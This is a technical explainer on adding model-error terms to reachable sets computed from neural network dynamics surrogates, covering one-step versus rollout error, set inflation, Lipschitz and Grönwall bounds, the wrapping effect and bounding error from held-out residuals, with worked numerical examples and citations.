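# Adding a model-error term to reachable sets computed from neural network dynamics models

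## Reachable sets, learned dynamics and the error between them

Reachability analysis is a family of methods for proving that a controlled system, such as a drone, a car or a robot arm, cannot enter a dangerous state within a given time. It follows a whole set of states, whereas simulation tries finitely many starting points and can miss a bad one between them. The analysis is now often done on a neural network trained to imitate the real machine, and a proof about the network may not hold for the machine. The usual remedy is to bound the difference between the two and enlarge the computed sets by that bound. The guarantee that the enlarged sets provide depends mostly on how the bound was obtained.

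### From an initial set to a flowpipe

Call the machine the plant. Its state $x$ is a list of numbers, for instance position and velocity. A controller $\pi$ reads the state and picks an input $u = \pi(x)$, and the plant's next-state map $f$ turns state and input into the state one time step later:

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, \pi(x_k)).$$

Plant and controller together form the closed loop. Nobody knows the starting state exactly, so the analysis begins from an initial set $\mathcal{X}_0$ that contains every starting state of interest. Everett, Habibi and How (2021), in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, define the reachable sets by a recursion, which in the present notation reads

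$$\mathcal{R}_0 = \mathcal{X}_0, \qquad \mathcal{R}_{k+1} = \{ f(x, \pi(x)) : x \in \mathcal{R}_k \}.$$

The reachable set $\mathcal{R}_k$ contains all the states that the closed loop can occupy at step $k$. The sequence $\mathcal{R}_0, \dots, \mathcal{R}_K$ is the flowpipe over the horizon $K$, also called the reachable tube. The unsafe set $\mathcal{U}$ contains the states to avoid, such as positions inside a wall. The controller is safe over the horizon if no $\mathcal{R}_k$ intersects $\mathcal{U}$.

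Exact reachable sets are rarely available. For hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with discrete switching, the reachability problem is undecidable in general (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019, *Case Study*). Even a single step is difficult with a neural network in the loop, because a box of states maps to a bent, possibly non-convex shape. Verifiers therefore compute an enclosure, a simpler set that is guaranteed to contain the exact one. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) start with a box of current states and compute lower and upper bounds on the next state. Those bounds form a new box, which becomes the input to the next step. According to *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025), such set-propagation methods often scale polynomially with the number of state variables, while the main alternatives scale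 exponentially.

If none of the enclosures intersects $\mathcal{U}$, the exact sets don't either, and the closed loop is safe. If one does, the result is inconclusive, because the plant might be able to crash or the enclosure might just be too loose.

This looseness covers errors in the model only by chance. The slack in an enclosure comes from bounding the map given to the verifier, so if the plant's map is different, the true states may lie outside the enclosure.

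### When the map is a neural network

Some plants have no usable equations. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) use a learned neural differential equation for complex manipulation tasks, and compute flowpipes for a robot that pushes a T-shaped block. In *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Conformal Inference*, Hashemi, Qin and colleagues (2023) start with only a set of trajectories from a system they treat as a black box. They train a network, which they call a surrogate, on those trajectories. Here $g$ denotes the surrogate's next-state map, the counterpart of $f$.

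Other plants have equations that the tools cannot handle. In *Neural Abstractions*, Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023) treat models whose rate of change can vary infinitely steeply near some states, which violates an assumption of many verifiers, including the established tool Flow\*. They train a network to imitate the equations. The network uses ReLU units (each outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise), so it divides the state space into polyhedra and is affine, a linear map plus a constant, on each one. Existing software can handle models of this piecewise affine form.

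A verifier that uses the learned model $g$ proves properties of $g$. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2024) trains controllers and proves them safe over $K$ steps. One of its motivating scenarios is a drone that needs 50 steps to get past a series of obstacles. The proofs assume that the next-state map is a ReLU network known to the verifier. The justification is that such networks can represent many systems exactly or approximately. If the network only approximates the system, the proofs cover the network and do not establish that the system is safe.

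Two lines of arithmetic show how badly this can go. Take a state with a single coordinate, fold the controller into both maps, and let

$$\text{surrogate: } x_{k+1} = 0.5\,x_k + 0.9$$
$$\text{plant: } x_{k+1} = 0.5\,x_k + 1.05$$

with initial set $[0, 1]$ and every state from 2 upwards unsafe. Any surrogate state below 1.8 leads to another state below 1.8, so the surrogate is provably safe for all time. The plant, started at 1, moves through 1.55, 1.825 and 1.9625 to about 2.03, and is unsafe on the fourth step. The proof contains no mistake. It is simply false of the plant.

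Ivanov and colleagues verified neural controllers for a small racing car against a handwritten model of its motion and its laser range-finder, then ran the controllers on the real car. The car drove safely in roughly 90% of runs when all reflective surfaces in the hallway were covered, but crashed more often when they were uncovered. Faulty laser readings caused the crashes, so an error term for the equations of motion alone would not have accounted for them. In *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers*, Gupta and Hwang (2020) likewise warn that a controller tuned on an inaccurate learned dynamics model can behave unexpectedly on the physical system and violate its safety constraints.

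### Two errors and one operation on sets

The gap between plant and surrogate has two natural measures. The one-step error compares their next states from the same true current state:

$$e(x) = f(x, \pi(x)) - g(x, \pi(x)).$$

A one-step error bound $\varepsilon$ is an upper limit on the absolute value of every coordinate of $e(x)$ for all $x$ in a stated region. In the example, the one-step error is 0.15 everywhere.

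The rollout error is the difference between the plant's true state and the surrogate's predicted state after $k$ steps, when both start from the same $x_0$ and the surrogate runs on its own predictions. From $x_0 = 1$, it is 0.15 after one step and 0.225 after two, because half of the first error carries over and the second step adds another 0.15. In this example, it reaches about 0.28 by step four and levels off below 0.3. In a system that amplifies errors, it can grow exponentially with the horizon.

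The literature uses "residual" for both one-step and rollout errors. In either case, a residual is an observed outcome minus the surrogate's prediction. *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one-step residuals, where the outcome is the next state. Hashemi and colleagues use the absolute value of rollout residuals, where the outcome is a coordinate of the whole trajectory, predicted from the initial state. Measuring a residual in one sense and using it in the other can invalidate a guarantee, as the following example shows.

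Enlarging a set by a set of possible errors calls for the Minkowski sum, written $\oplus$. It consists of every sum of one element from each set:

$$A \oplus B = \{a + b : a \in A,\ b \in B\}.$$

For boxes, it is enough to add the lower limits and add the upper limits. If a predicted set is $[0, 2] \times [1, 3]$, and the error may reach 0.1 in the first coordinate and 0.5 in the second, then

$$([0,2] \times [1,3]) \oplus ([-0.1, 0.1] \times [-0.5, 0.5]) = [-0.1, 2.1] \times [0.5, 3.5].$$

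Sums of arbitrary shapes can take a lot of computation, which is one reason to use boxes. *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers* (2025) uses boxes, widening an interval computed from a network by a radius $r$ at each end.

### Where the error term enters

Inflation, the enlargement of a computed set by the possible errors, can happen inside the recursion. Let $E = [-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]^n$ be the box of possible one-step errors for a state with $n$ coordinates. Then compute

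$$\hat{\mathcal{R}}_0 = \mathcal{X}_0, \qquad \hat{\mathcal{R}}_{k+1} = \{ g(x, \pi(x)) : x \in \hat{\mathcal{R}}_k \} \oplus E.$$

This follows by induction. Suppose the true state $x_k$ lies in $\hat{\mathcal{R}}_k$. The plant's next state equals the surrogate's next state plus $e(x_k)$, and $e(x_k)$ lies in $E$, so $x_{k+1}$ lies in $\hat{\mathcal{R}}_{k+1}$. The error bound must hold on all of $\hat{\mathcal{R}}_k$, including the part that earlier inflation added. Huang and colleagues enforce a condition of this kind and refuse a certificate if the tube leaves the region where they have an error bound.

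The verifier treats the error as a disturbance that may take a new value at every step. Abate and colleagues model this disturbance in continuous time as a bounded term added to the network's predicted rate of change. Gupta and Hwang assume an adversary picks the worst admissible error at each state.

Alternatively, one can inflate the sets once, after computing the surrogate's complete flowpipe. If $\bar{\mathcal{R}}_k$ is the surrogate's reachable set at step $k$, computed without an error term, and $E_k$ contains every possible rollout error at that step, the enlarged set is $\bar{\mathcal{R}}_k \oplus E_k$. Hashemi and colleagues build their flowpipes this way. Their error box has zero width at step 0 because prediction starts from the true initial state.

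The table below follows the one-dimensional example, rounded to three decimals. The last column applies $\varepsilon = 0.15$ inside the recursion.

| Step | Surrogate's reachable set | Plant, started at 1 | Rollout error | Set inflated at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0, 1] | 1 | 0 | [0, 1] |
| 1 | [0.9, 1.4] | 1.55 | 0.15 | [0.75, 1.55] |
| 2 | [1.35, 1.6] | 1.825 | 0.225 | [1.125, 1.825] |
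| 3 | [1.575, 1.7] | 1.963 | 0.263 | [1.313, 1.963] |
| 4 | [1.688, 1.75] | 2.031 | 0.281 | [1.406, 2.031] |

At step four the repeatedly inflated set extends past 2, so the analysis no longer falsely proves safety. Adding the rollout error of 0.281 once to the surrogate's final set gives the same interval, $[1.406, 2.031]$, though this match is a coincidence of this simple linear system. Adding the one-step bound of 0.15 once gives only $[1.538, 1.9]$, which wrongly suggests safety because it stays below 2 and misses the true state. A one-step error bound therefore has to be added at every step of the recursion, and inflating a finished flowpipe requires a bound on rollout error.

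One-step errors can be measured from isolated transitions, and a bound that covers all the relevant pairs of state and input still holds if the controller changes. Rollout errors must be measured from whole trajectories, and a bound on them holds only for one controller, one initial set and one horizon. But with a rollout bound, the verifier can analyse the surrogate without modification.

*Guaranteed Reach-Avoid for Black-Box Systems through Narrow Gaps via Neural Network Reachability* (Chung, Jung and colleagues, 2024) enlarges the obstacles rather than the flowpipe, using a separate box of trajectory errors for each time interval. It also shrinks the goal region by the error at the final time. When $E_k$ is symmetric about zero, the obstacle check is equivalent to enlarging the flowpipe, because $\bar{\mathcal{R}}_k \oplus E_k$ misses an obstacle exactly when $\bar{\mathcal{R}}_k$ misses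 the obstacle enlarged by $E_k$.

Some uncertainty terms cover neither error. Shen and Chou list modelling error among the reasons the true state may differ from the estimate, and represent the uncertainty by a box around the initial state. That box covers error in the starting point, but not the new error that the network introduces at each later step.

### Three kinds of claim

Two flowpipes can look identical on a plot but support different statements about the plant, because the statements differ in what they quantify over and what they assume.

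The strongest kind of claim about the error covers every state in a set, for example that for every state in $[0, 2]$, the surrogate's next state is within 0.15 of the plant's. A single state with a gap of 0.16 refutes this claim, however rare that state is. Abate and colleagues give a claim of this form to a solver, which searches the whole region for a counterexample and either finds one or proves that none exists. This is possible because they have equations to compare the network with. The certified error bound is therefore relative to those equations, and it doesn't establish whether they describe the physical machine.

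Measurements alone cannot support a claim this strong. Huang and colleagues prove this for a fixed sequence of inputs and any model of the plant. Suppose the inputs lead to a state with no measurement nearby. Two plants can agree at every measured point while, at that state, one has an extra error of $+a$ in some coordinate and the other $-a$. Both produce the same data, but one step later their states are $2a$ apart. The data do not limit $a$, so without a further assumption, a method that must be correct for both plants has to return either no set or one of unbounded width.

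One such addition is an estimated or declared constant, which makes the resulting claim conditional. For example, if the surrogate's error changes by at most 0.1 per unit of state, then every trajectory from $[0, 1]$ stays inside the flowpipe. A trajectory that escapes even though the constant is correct would refute this claim and expose a mistake in the proof. Two noise-free measurements whose errors differ by 0.3 at states one unit apart would instead show that 0.1 is too small. The conditional claim would still be true, but it would no longer guarantee that trajectories stay inside the flowpipe. Huang and colleagues run a check of this sort before they certify anything, and they stress that passing it does not prove the constant holds away from the data. Chung and colleagues use the word "guaranteed" in their title, but their claim is also conditional, because they take their error boxes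 from sampled trajectories and assume that these are upper bounds.

A statistical claim replaces "every" with a probability: "With probability at least 0.99 over the random draw of the calibration trajectories and of one new trajectory, the new trajectory stays inside the flowpipe." Calibration trajectories are data withheld from training and used only to measure the surrogate's error. Hashemi and colleagues use conformal prediction to make claims of this form, with a failure probability of 0.01 for an adaptive cruise controller. A single escape doesn't refute such a claim, because the claim allows for some escapes. Refuting it would require repeating the whole procedure many times, with fresh calibration data and a fresh trajectory each time, and counting the escapes. In 1,000 repetitions, about ten escapes would be consistent with the claim, but forty would be strong evidence against it.

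Even when the propagation is sound, a reachable set is no more certain than the assumptions used to compute it. Gupta and Hwang's method returns an unqualified verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" after letting the adversary try every error in its set. That set is a high-confidence estimate from validation data, so a "safe" verdict holds with at most the same confidence and is not a guarantee about every state.

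## How a one-step error bound grows over the horizon

The induction sketched above needs a one-step error bound that holds everywhere the inflated sets reach. In practice, the bound covers only a limited region, and the inflation accumulates at each step. After 20 steps, a one-step error of 0.02 can grow to a prediction error of 0.18 or 1.15, depending on whether the closed loop shrinks or amplifies differences between states.

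### The inclusion theorem

Write $f_\pi(x) = f(x, \pi(x))$ and $g_\pi(x) = g(x, \pi(x))$ for the closed-loop next-state maps of the plant and the surrogate. Let $\|\cdot\|$ be the max norm, the largest absolute coordinate, so that the box $E = [-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]^n$ is the ball of radius $\varepsilon$. Let $D$ be the region on which the error bound holds. The theorem has four premises:

1. The first set contains every initial state: $\mathcal{X}_0 \subseteq \hat{\mathcal{R}}_0$.
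2. The one-step error is at most $\varepsilon$ on $D$: $\|f_\pi(x) - g_\pi(x)\| \le \varepsilon$ for every $x \in D$.
3. Each new set contains the inflated image of the last one: $\hat{\mathcal{R}}_{k+1} \supseteq g_\pi(\hat{\mathcal{R}}_k) \oplus E$ for $k = 0, \dots, K-1$.
4. The sets stay inside $D$: $\hat{\mathcal{R}}_k \subseteq D$ for $k = 0, \dots, K-1$.

Then every true trajectory that starts in $\mathcal{X}_0$ satisfies $x_k \in \hat{\mathcal{R}}_k$ for $k = 0, \dots, K$.

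The proof is the induction from the previous section with $D$ added. The first premise covers step 0. If $x_k$ lies in $\hat{\mathcal{R}}_k$ for some $k < K$, it also lies in $D$ by the fourth premise, so the error bound applies and $x_{k+1}$ lies in $\hat{\mathcal{R}}_{k+1}$ by the third premise. The last set, $\hat{\mathcal{R}}_K$, need not lie in $D$ because no further step starts from it.

This argument does not require the maps to be continuous, and no Lipschitz constant appears in it. *GPU-Parallel Linearization Error Bounds for Real-Time Robust Optimal Control* (2026) proves an inclusion of the same form by the same induction, with the disturbance being the error from replacing a nonlinear model with a linear one.

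The third premise is about the verifier, and software can violate it. *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (2026) gives an example for the tool Flow\*, using $\dot{x} = x^2$ with initial states between 7/8 and 9/8. The tool's upper bound for a step of 1/1024 is about $1.3 \times 10^{-7}$ below a value that the exact solution reaches. If a safety limit is placed in that gap, Flow\* reports "SAFE" although the trajectory crosses the limit. The inclusion is therefore false, even though the gap is tiny compared with a modelling error of 0.02.

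### Why the argument is not circular

The error bound holds only in $D$, so applying it requires knowing that the plant is in $D$. The flowpipe shows this, and although the flowpipe itself relies on the error bound, the argument is not circular. The step from $k$ to $k+1$ uses the bound only at $x_k$, and the earlier steps have already established where $x_k$ lies. The fourth premise concerns only computed sets, so the verifier can check it without observing the plant.

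In the example from the previous section, suppose the bound of 0.15 holds only on $D = [0, 2]$. The inflated sets up to step three lie inside $D$, so the set at step four, $[1.406, 2.031]$, contains every true state at that step. But this set extends past 2, where the surrogate's error could be arbitrarily large, so the theorem gives no guarantee for step five.

Some theorems assume containment without proving it. *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers* bounds the distance between a system with its original controller and the same system with a neural imitation of that controller. Its theorem assumes a compact set that contains the trajectories of both systems, even though the original system's reachable sets are unknown. Removing this assumption requires a proof that the inflated sets stay inside the compact set, and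 in continuous time that proof can't use induction over time steps.

*Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* (2026) gives an argument that fills this gap, but for the error of a numerical solution instead of a surrogate. The argument relies on a margin between the numerical solution and the edge of the region where the error estimate is valid. Suppose the numerical solution keeps every coordinate within $M$, and the error estimate is valid out to $M + 2$. If the true solution left the region of size $M + 1$, there would be a first numerical step by which it had left. The error estimate applies up to that step and puts the true solution within some $\delta < 1$ of the numerical one. The true solution would then still be inside $M + 1$, a contradiction.

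Enlarging $D$ gives the reachable sets more room, but it usually also increases $\varepsilon$, the largest error on $D$. The sets then grow and may need a still larger $D$. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (2020) instead fixes a "trusted domain" around the training data and plans only motions that keep the system inside it. *Statistical Safety and Robustness Guarantees for Feedback Motion Planning* (2022) checks both the planned path and the entire tube of possible deviations against such a domain. *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (2021) points out that the controller also matters, because a poor one lets the system reach more states, where the model errors may be larger.

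### The recursion and its sum

The theorem yields sets but no quick estimate of their size. For that, compare a true trajectory $x_k$ with the surrogate's rollout $\hat{x}_k$ from the same initial state, and let $e_k = \|x_k - \hat{x}_k\|$ be the size of the rollout error. Adding and subtracting $g_\pi(x_k)$ gives

$$x_{k+1} - \hat{x}_{k+1} = \underbrace{f_\pi(x_k) - g_\pi(x_k)}_{\text{new error}} + \underbrace{g_\pi(x_k) - g_\pi(\hat{x}_k)}_{\text{old error, carried forward}}.$$

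The new error is at most $\varepsilon$. If $g_\pi$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, it sends two states at distance $d$ to states at most $Ld$ apart, so the carried error is at most $L e_k$. Hence

$$e_{k+1} \le L\, e_k + \varepsilon, \qquad e_0 = 0.$$

Applying this repeatedly gives $e_1 \le \varepsilon$, then $e_2 \le \varepsilon(1 + L)$, and in general

$$e_K \le \varepsilon\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{K-1}) = \begin{cases} \varepsilon\,\dfrac{L^K - 1}{L - 1} & \text{if } L \ne 1, \\[2mm] K\varepsilon & \text{if } L = 1. \end{cases}$$

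For $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the bound develops as follows:

| Steps | $L = 0.9$ | $L = 1$ | $L = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 1.15 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 23.3 |

The three cases barely differ over five steps. By step 20, the bound for $L = 1.1$ is more than six times the bound for $L = 0.9$, and by step 50 it is useless for most purposes. The bounds differ because $L$ determines whether errors from earlier steps grow or shrink. When $L = 1.1$, the error from the first step has grown to 0.12 by step 20, while the error from the last step is still 0.02. When $L < 1$, earlier errors shrink and the total never exceeds $\varepsilon/(1 - L)$, which is 0.2 for $L = 0.9$.

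This is the smallest bound that follows from $\varepsilon$ and $L$ alone. For example, if the surrogate is $x_{k+1} = L x_k$, the plant is $x_{k+1} = L x_k + 0.02$, and both start at 0, then the surrogate stays at 0 and the plant's state equals the sum at every step. The error in this example therefore matches every entry in the table.

The bound on $e_k$ can serve as the rollout error box $E_k$ for inflating a finished flowpipe, provided that $\varepsilon$ and $L$ are valid on a region that contains the inflated sets. If the images under the surrogate are computed exactly, inflating at every step never gives a larger set than this method and often gives a smaller one, because it accounts for how much the surrogate expands or contracts errors in each region and direction, while the scalar bound uses the single constant $L$ throughout.

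### Which Lipschitz constant

Adding and subtracting $f_\pi(\hat{x}_k)$ instead of $g_\pi(x_k)$ gives the same recursion, except that the new error is the difference between the two maps at the predicted state $\hat{x}_k$, and $L$ is the plant's constant. *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry* (Bhand and Joshi, 2026) uses this form, with errors taken along the predicted trajectory and the constant taken from the map that generates the reference trajectory. *Unrolled gradients in disguise* (Janvier and Meunier, 2026) takes the error at true states and uses the surrogate's constant.

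For a plant without known equations, the surrogate's constant is usually the only one available. Software can compute an upper bound on it from the network's weights, whereas the plant's constant would have to be assumed. The drawback of using the surrogate's constant is that $\varepsilon$ must hold at the true states, which can be anywhere in the inflated flowpipe. If errors are measured at predicted states instead, $\varepsilon$ needs to hold only on the surrogate's own flowpipe, which is smaller and known in advance. This version suits a surrogate trained on a reference model, because the model's equations can be used to compute both the error at any predicted state and the constant $L$.

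The two versions can give very different bounds. Let the closed-loop plant be $f_\pi(x) = 0.9x$ and the surrogate $g_\pi(x) = 0.9x + 0.02\sin(50x)$. They never differ by more than 0.02, but the surrogate's slope reaches 1.9, and with $L = 1.9$ the bound after 20 steps exceeds 8,000. With the plant's constant of 0.9, the bound is 0.18. Both bounds are correct, but someone who does not know the plant's constant can compute only the first. Janvier and Meunier conclude that a network with a low one-step error can still produce diverging trajectories if its Lipschitz constant is large, and they describe a trade-off between smoothness and expressiveness.

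In either version, $L$ has to describe the closed loop, because a difference in state also changes the input the controller applies, which may shrink or enlarge the difference. For example, the surrogate $g(x, u) = 1.1x + u$ multiplies differences by 1.1 when the input is held fixed. Under the controller $u = -0.2x$, the closed loop is $0.9x$, and the bound at step 20 drops from 1.15 to 0.18. Ignoring the controller can also make the bound false. For $g(x, u) = 0.9x + u$ and $u = 0.2x$, the fixed-input constant is 0.9, but the closed loop multiplies differences by 1.1, so the error at step 20 could be about six times the claimed bound of 0.18.

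A common shortcut is to bound the surrogate and the controller separately and combine the constants as $L_x + L_u L_\pi$, where $L_x$ and $L_u$ measure the surrogate's sensitivity to state and input, and $L_\pi$ measures the controller's sensitivity to state. This is always valid, but it ignores the sign of the feedback, so stabilising feedback increases the constant just as destabilising feedback would. In the first of these two examples, the shortcut gives $1.1 + 1 \times 0.2 = 1.3$ instead of 0.9, and the bound after 20 steps is 12.6.

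Bhand and Joshi trained world models, networks that predict a compressed representation of future observations, and measured how far pairs of these representations moved apart over 20 predicted steps. On the Pendulum control task, the 95th percentile of the ratio between final and initial distance was 2.51 with ordinary training and 1.74 with a loss term that rewards consistent long predictions. On CartPole it stayed around 3. Both members of each pair received the same random actions, so these ratios describe the model without feedback, and a controller that reacts to the state could raise or lower them. Bhand and Joshi also stress that these sample percentiles do not certify a Lipschitz constant.

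Feedback with $L < 1$ is called contracting, because any two trajectories under it approach each other. In the extreme case $L = 0$, a feedback law that removes the whole deviation within one step holds the error at $\varepsilon$. Whether a loop counts as contracting also depends on how one measures distance. Consider the closed loop

$$x_{k+1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} x_k.$$

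The system is stable, and all its trajectories converge to 0. In the max norm, however, its Lipschitz constant is 2.5, because a difference in the second coordinate briefly produces a larger one in the first, and the bound for $\varepsilon = 0.02$ after 20 steps is over a million. Measuring the second coordinate in units ten times smaller changes the entry 2 to 0.2 and lowers the constant to 0.7. The one-step error bound in the second coordinate becomes 0.2 in the new units, so the accumulated bound levels off below $0.2/0.3 \approx 0.67$ in those units. *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics* automates the choice of scale by training the dynamics model, a state-dependent measure of distance and a controller together, so that the closed loop contracts in that measure.

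### Continuous time

Many plants and some surrogates have rates of change instead of next-state maps. Let the closed-loop plant follow $\dot{x} = F(x)$ and the surrogate $\dot{\hat{x}} = G(\hat{x})$, where $F$ and $G$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$ and $G$ has Lipschitz constant $L$. Here $\varepsilon$ is an error per unit of time. Integrating both equations and splitting the difference as before gives

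$$e(t) \le \varepsilon t + L \int_0^t e(s)\, ds.$$

The unknown error appears on both sides. Grönwall's inequality turns a bound of this type into an explicit one:

$$e(t) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{L}\left(\exp(Lt) - 1\right).$$

Janvier and Meunier give the full proof, along with a sharper version that integrates the error along the true trajectory with weight $\exp(L(t - s))$. Early errors count most, as in the discrete sum. The discrete and continuous bounds approach each other as the time step shrinks. With $L = 1$ per second, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ per second and steps of 0.1 seconds, Euler's method, the simplest discretisation, has a Lipschitz constant of 1.1 and a one-step error of 0.02. After 20 steps, or two seconds, the discrete bound is 1.15. Grönwall's is 1.28 because it compounds the errors continuously.

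Unlike the discrete bound, this one grows exponentially even if the closed loop contracts, because a Lipschitz constant is never negative. For $\dot{x} = -x$, trajectories approach each other, yet $L = 1$ and the bound after two seconds is again 1.28. A one-sided Lipschitz constant $c$ avoids this problem. It is an upper limit on the relative rate at which the distance between two trajectories grows, so it is negative when they approach each other. For $\dot{x} = -x$ it is $-1$, and replacing $L$ by $c$ in the formula gives 0.17 after two seconds and never more than 0.2. *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability* uses a one-sided constant that may vary over time, so a period of contraction can offset an earlier period of growth.

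### Slack in the bound and in the sets

Observed rollout errors are often far below the worst case, partly because one-step errors cancel. Suppose the errors are independent, each is $+0.02$ or $-0.02$ with equal probability, and $L = 1$. The root-mean-square error after 20 steps is about 0.09. Reaching the bound of 0.40 requires 20 errors of the same sign, which happens in about one in 500,000 trajectories. Conformal calibration on whole trajectories can take advantage of this cancellation, though the guarantee is then statistical.

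However, a surrogate's errors need not be independent from step to step. A network that slightly underestimates friction will make errors in the same direction at step after step, and the total can then come close to the bound. The bound is also loose because it applies the largest error and the strongest stretching in $D$ at every step, even if the trajectory spends most of its time where both are smaller. Error bounds that vary with the state reduce the excess that comes from using the largest error everywhere.

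The verifier also enlarges the reachable set when it replaces the set with a simpler shape at each step, which is called the wrapping effect. For example, suppose the surrogate rotates the state by 45 degrees at each step. Rotating a square doesn't change its size, but the smallest axis-aligned box around the rotated square is wider than the original by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. If the verifier replaces the set with such a box at every step, each rotation acts on the whole box, including the corners added at the previous step. After 20 steps the width has grown by a factor of 1,024, even though the rotation itself doesn't stretch the set.

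Boxing also enlarges the error term. If the same rotation starts from a single point with $\varepsilon = 0.02$, each exact set is a sum of small rotated squares, and after 20 steps it extends about 0.48 from its centre in each coordinate. With boxing at every step, it extends about 49. A more accurate network would shrink both figures in the same proportion, so they would still differ by a factor of about 100.

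Zonotopes can reduce the wrapping effect. A zonotope is a symmetric polytope built as a Minkowski sum of line segments, and it can represent the rotated squares exactly. But each inflation by a box adds one segment per coordinate, so verifiers must periodically simplify the shape. *RAZeR* (2026) shows that simplifying by repeated boxing brings the wrapping effect back, so it evaluates simplifications by their effect over later steps as well as the volume they add immediately.

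Another option is to box less often. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022), which computes the states that could lead to a given target, keeps the constraints of all steps in one optimisation problem and boxes only the final set. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) also reports that treating several steps at once gives tighter sets but needs more computation. Including an error term adds an unknown disturbance to the joint problem for every step.

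Long horizons still take a lot of computation, even with these precautions. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026) limits wrapping by following only the boundary of the reachable set. On one test problem, its method needed at most 10 initial boxes and 0.31 seconds for time horizons up to 2, but 56 boxes and about 20 seconds for a horizon of 4. Contraction also helps, and *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) uses contraction rates to bound how inaccurate the enclosures can become.

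### The largest error a proof can tolerate

The recursion also works backwards. Suppose the surrogate's flowpipe stays at least a distance $m$ from the unsafe set. The plant is safe if the rollout error stays below $m$, which holds whenever

$$\varepsilon < m\,\frac{L - 1}{L^K - 1} \quad (L \ne 1), \qquad \varepsilon < \frac{m}{K} \quad (L = 1).$$

For $m = 0.5$, $L = 1.1$ and $K = 20$, the largest tolerable one-step error is about 0.0087, so a surrogate with an error of 0.02 would need to be more than twice as accurate. Changing the controller to lower $L$ might be easier, since an error of 0.02 is acceptable if $L$ is at most about 1.02. The limit rises to 0.057 for $L = 0.9$ and $K = 20$, and falls to 0.0004 for $L = 1.1$ and $K = 50$.

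These figures assume the same margin at every step. If the surrogate comes within 0.5 of an obstacle only at step five and stays much farther away afterwards, the margin at step five allows a one-step error of 0.08 even for $L = 1.1$. A less pessimistic calculation divides the margin at each step by the sum up to that step and takes the smallest result.

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, looked for such a limit by varying the disturbance in the mountain car problem, a standard test in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth in a valley to reach the top of a hill. A neural network controller chose to push left, push right or coast. The car's equations of motion were known, and the error term was a disturbance of at most $w$ added to the push, which had size 1. At each step the push changes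 the velocity by 0.0015 times its value, so a disturbance level $w$ corresponds to a velocity error of $0.0015w$.

They divided the state space into 341,523 cells, used a verifier to find every action the network could choose in each cell, and computed which cells the car could reach next. Starting from all cells at once, they followed the reachable set until only goal states remained. This proved that the car reaches the goal from every starting state for disturbances up to $w = 0.25$. In 10,000 simulations with a disturbance that always opposed the car's push, the car reached the goal for every $w$ below 0.5.

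The real limit therefore lies between 0.25 and about 0.5, so the proof may cover only half of the disturbance that is actually tolerable. Julian and Kochenderfer attribute part of the gap to the cells. If the computed successors of a cell include the cell itself, the analysis cannot rule out the car staying there forever, even if no real trajectory does. They split such cells until the overlap disappeared, and suggest that even smaller cells could narrow the gap.

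A third set of runs used a disturbance drawn at random from $[-w, w]$ at each step. The time needed to reach the goal did not change with $w$, because the random pushes averaged out. A tester who relied on these runs would have found no limit, even though a persistent disturbance of 0.5 was enough to matter.

In the second example, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, the guarantee depends sharply on the assumed range of pilot acceleration. The proof rules out a near collision for 40 seconds if pilots who follow an advisory accelerate at between a quarter and a third of $g$, the acceleration due to gravity. If they may accelerate at up to half of $g$, the reachable set overlaps the collision region, so the analysis can no longer rule out a near collision.

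## Using the largest held-out residual as the error bound

The calculations above take $\varepsilon$ as given. When the plant's equations are unknown, the simplest way to get $\varepsilon$ is to test the surrogate on held-out data and use the largest error.

The recipe needs recorded transitions, each made up of a state $x_i$, an input $u_i$ and the next state $x_i^+$. An engineer sets some of them aside, trains the surrogate on the rest, and computes the largest residual in each coordinate $j$ over the $N$ held-out transitions:

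$$\hat\varepsilon_j = \max_{i=1,\dots,N} \left| x^+_{i,j} - g_j(x_i, u_i) \right|.$$

The box $\hat E = [-\hat\varepsilon_1, \hat\varepsilon_1] \times \dots \times [-\hat\varepsilon_n, \hat\varepsilon_n]$ then replaces $E$ in the recursion. Each coordinate has its own width because a position in metres and an angle in radians can have very different errors.

Training data can't be used to set the error bound, because a flexible network can fit its training points almost exactly and still be wrong between them. If an engineer trains twenty networks and keeps the one with the smallest maximum residual on a held-out set, that maximum is probably too low as well, so the chosen network's residuals need to be measured on fresh data.

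### An error box in a Hamilton-Jacobi equation

Gupta and Hwang use a variant of this recipe. They compare their network's predictions with validation transitions and build a box centred on zero. In their ground-robot experiments, the box's half-width is three standard deviations of the validation residuals rather than the largest residual. If the errors are normally distributed with mean zero, about 0.27% of them fall outside the box in each coordinate. If they have mean zero but aren't normally distributed, the share can reach 11%. A constant nonzero error always falls outside, because its standard deviation is zero and the box has no width.

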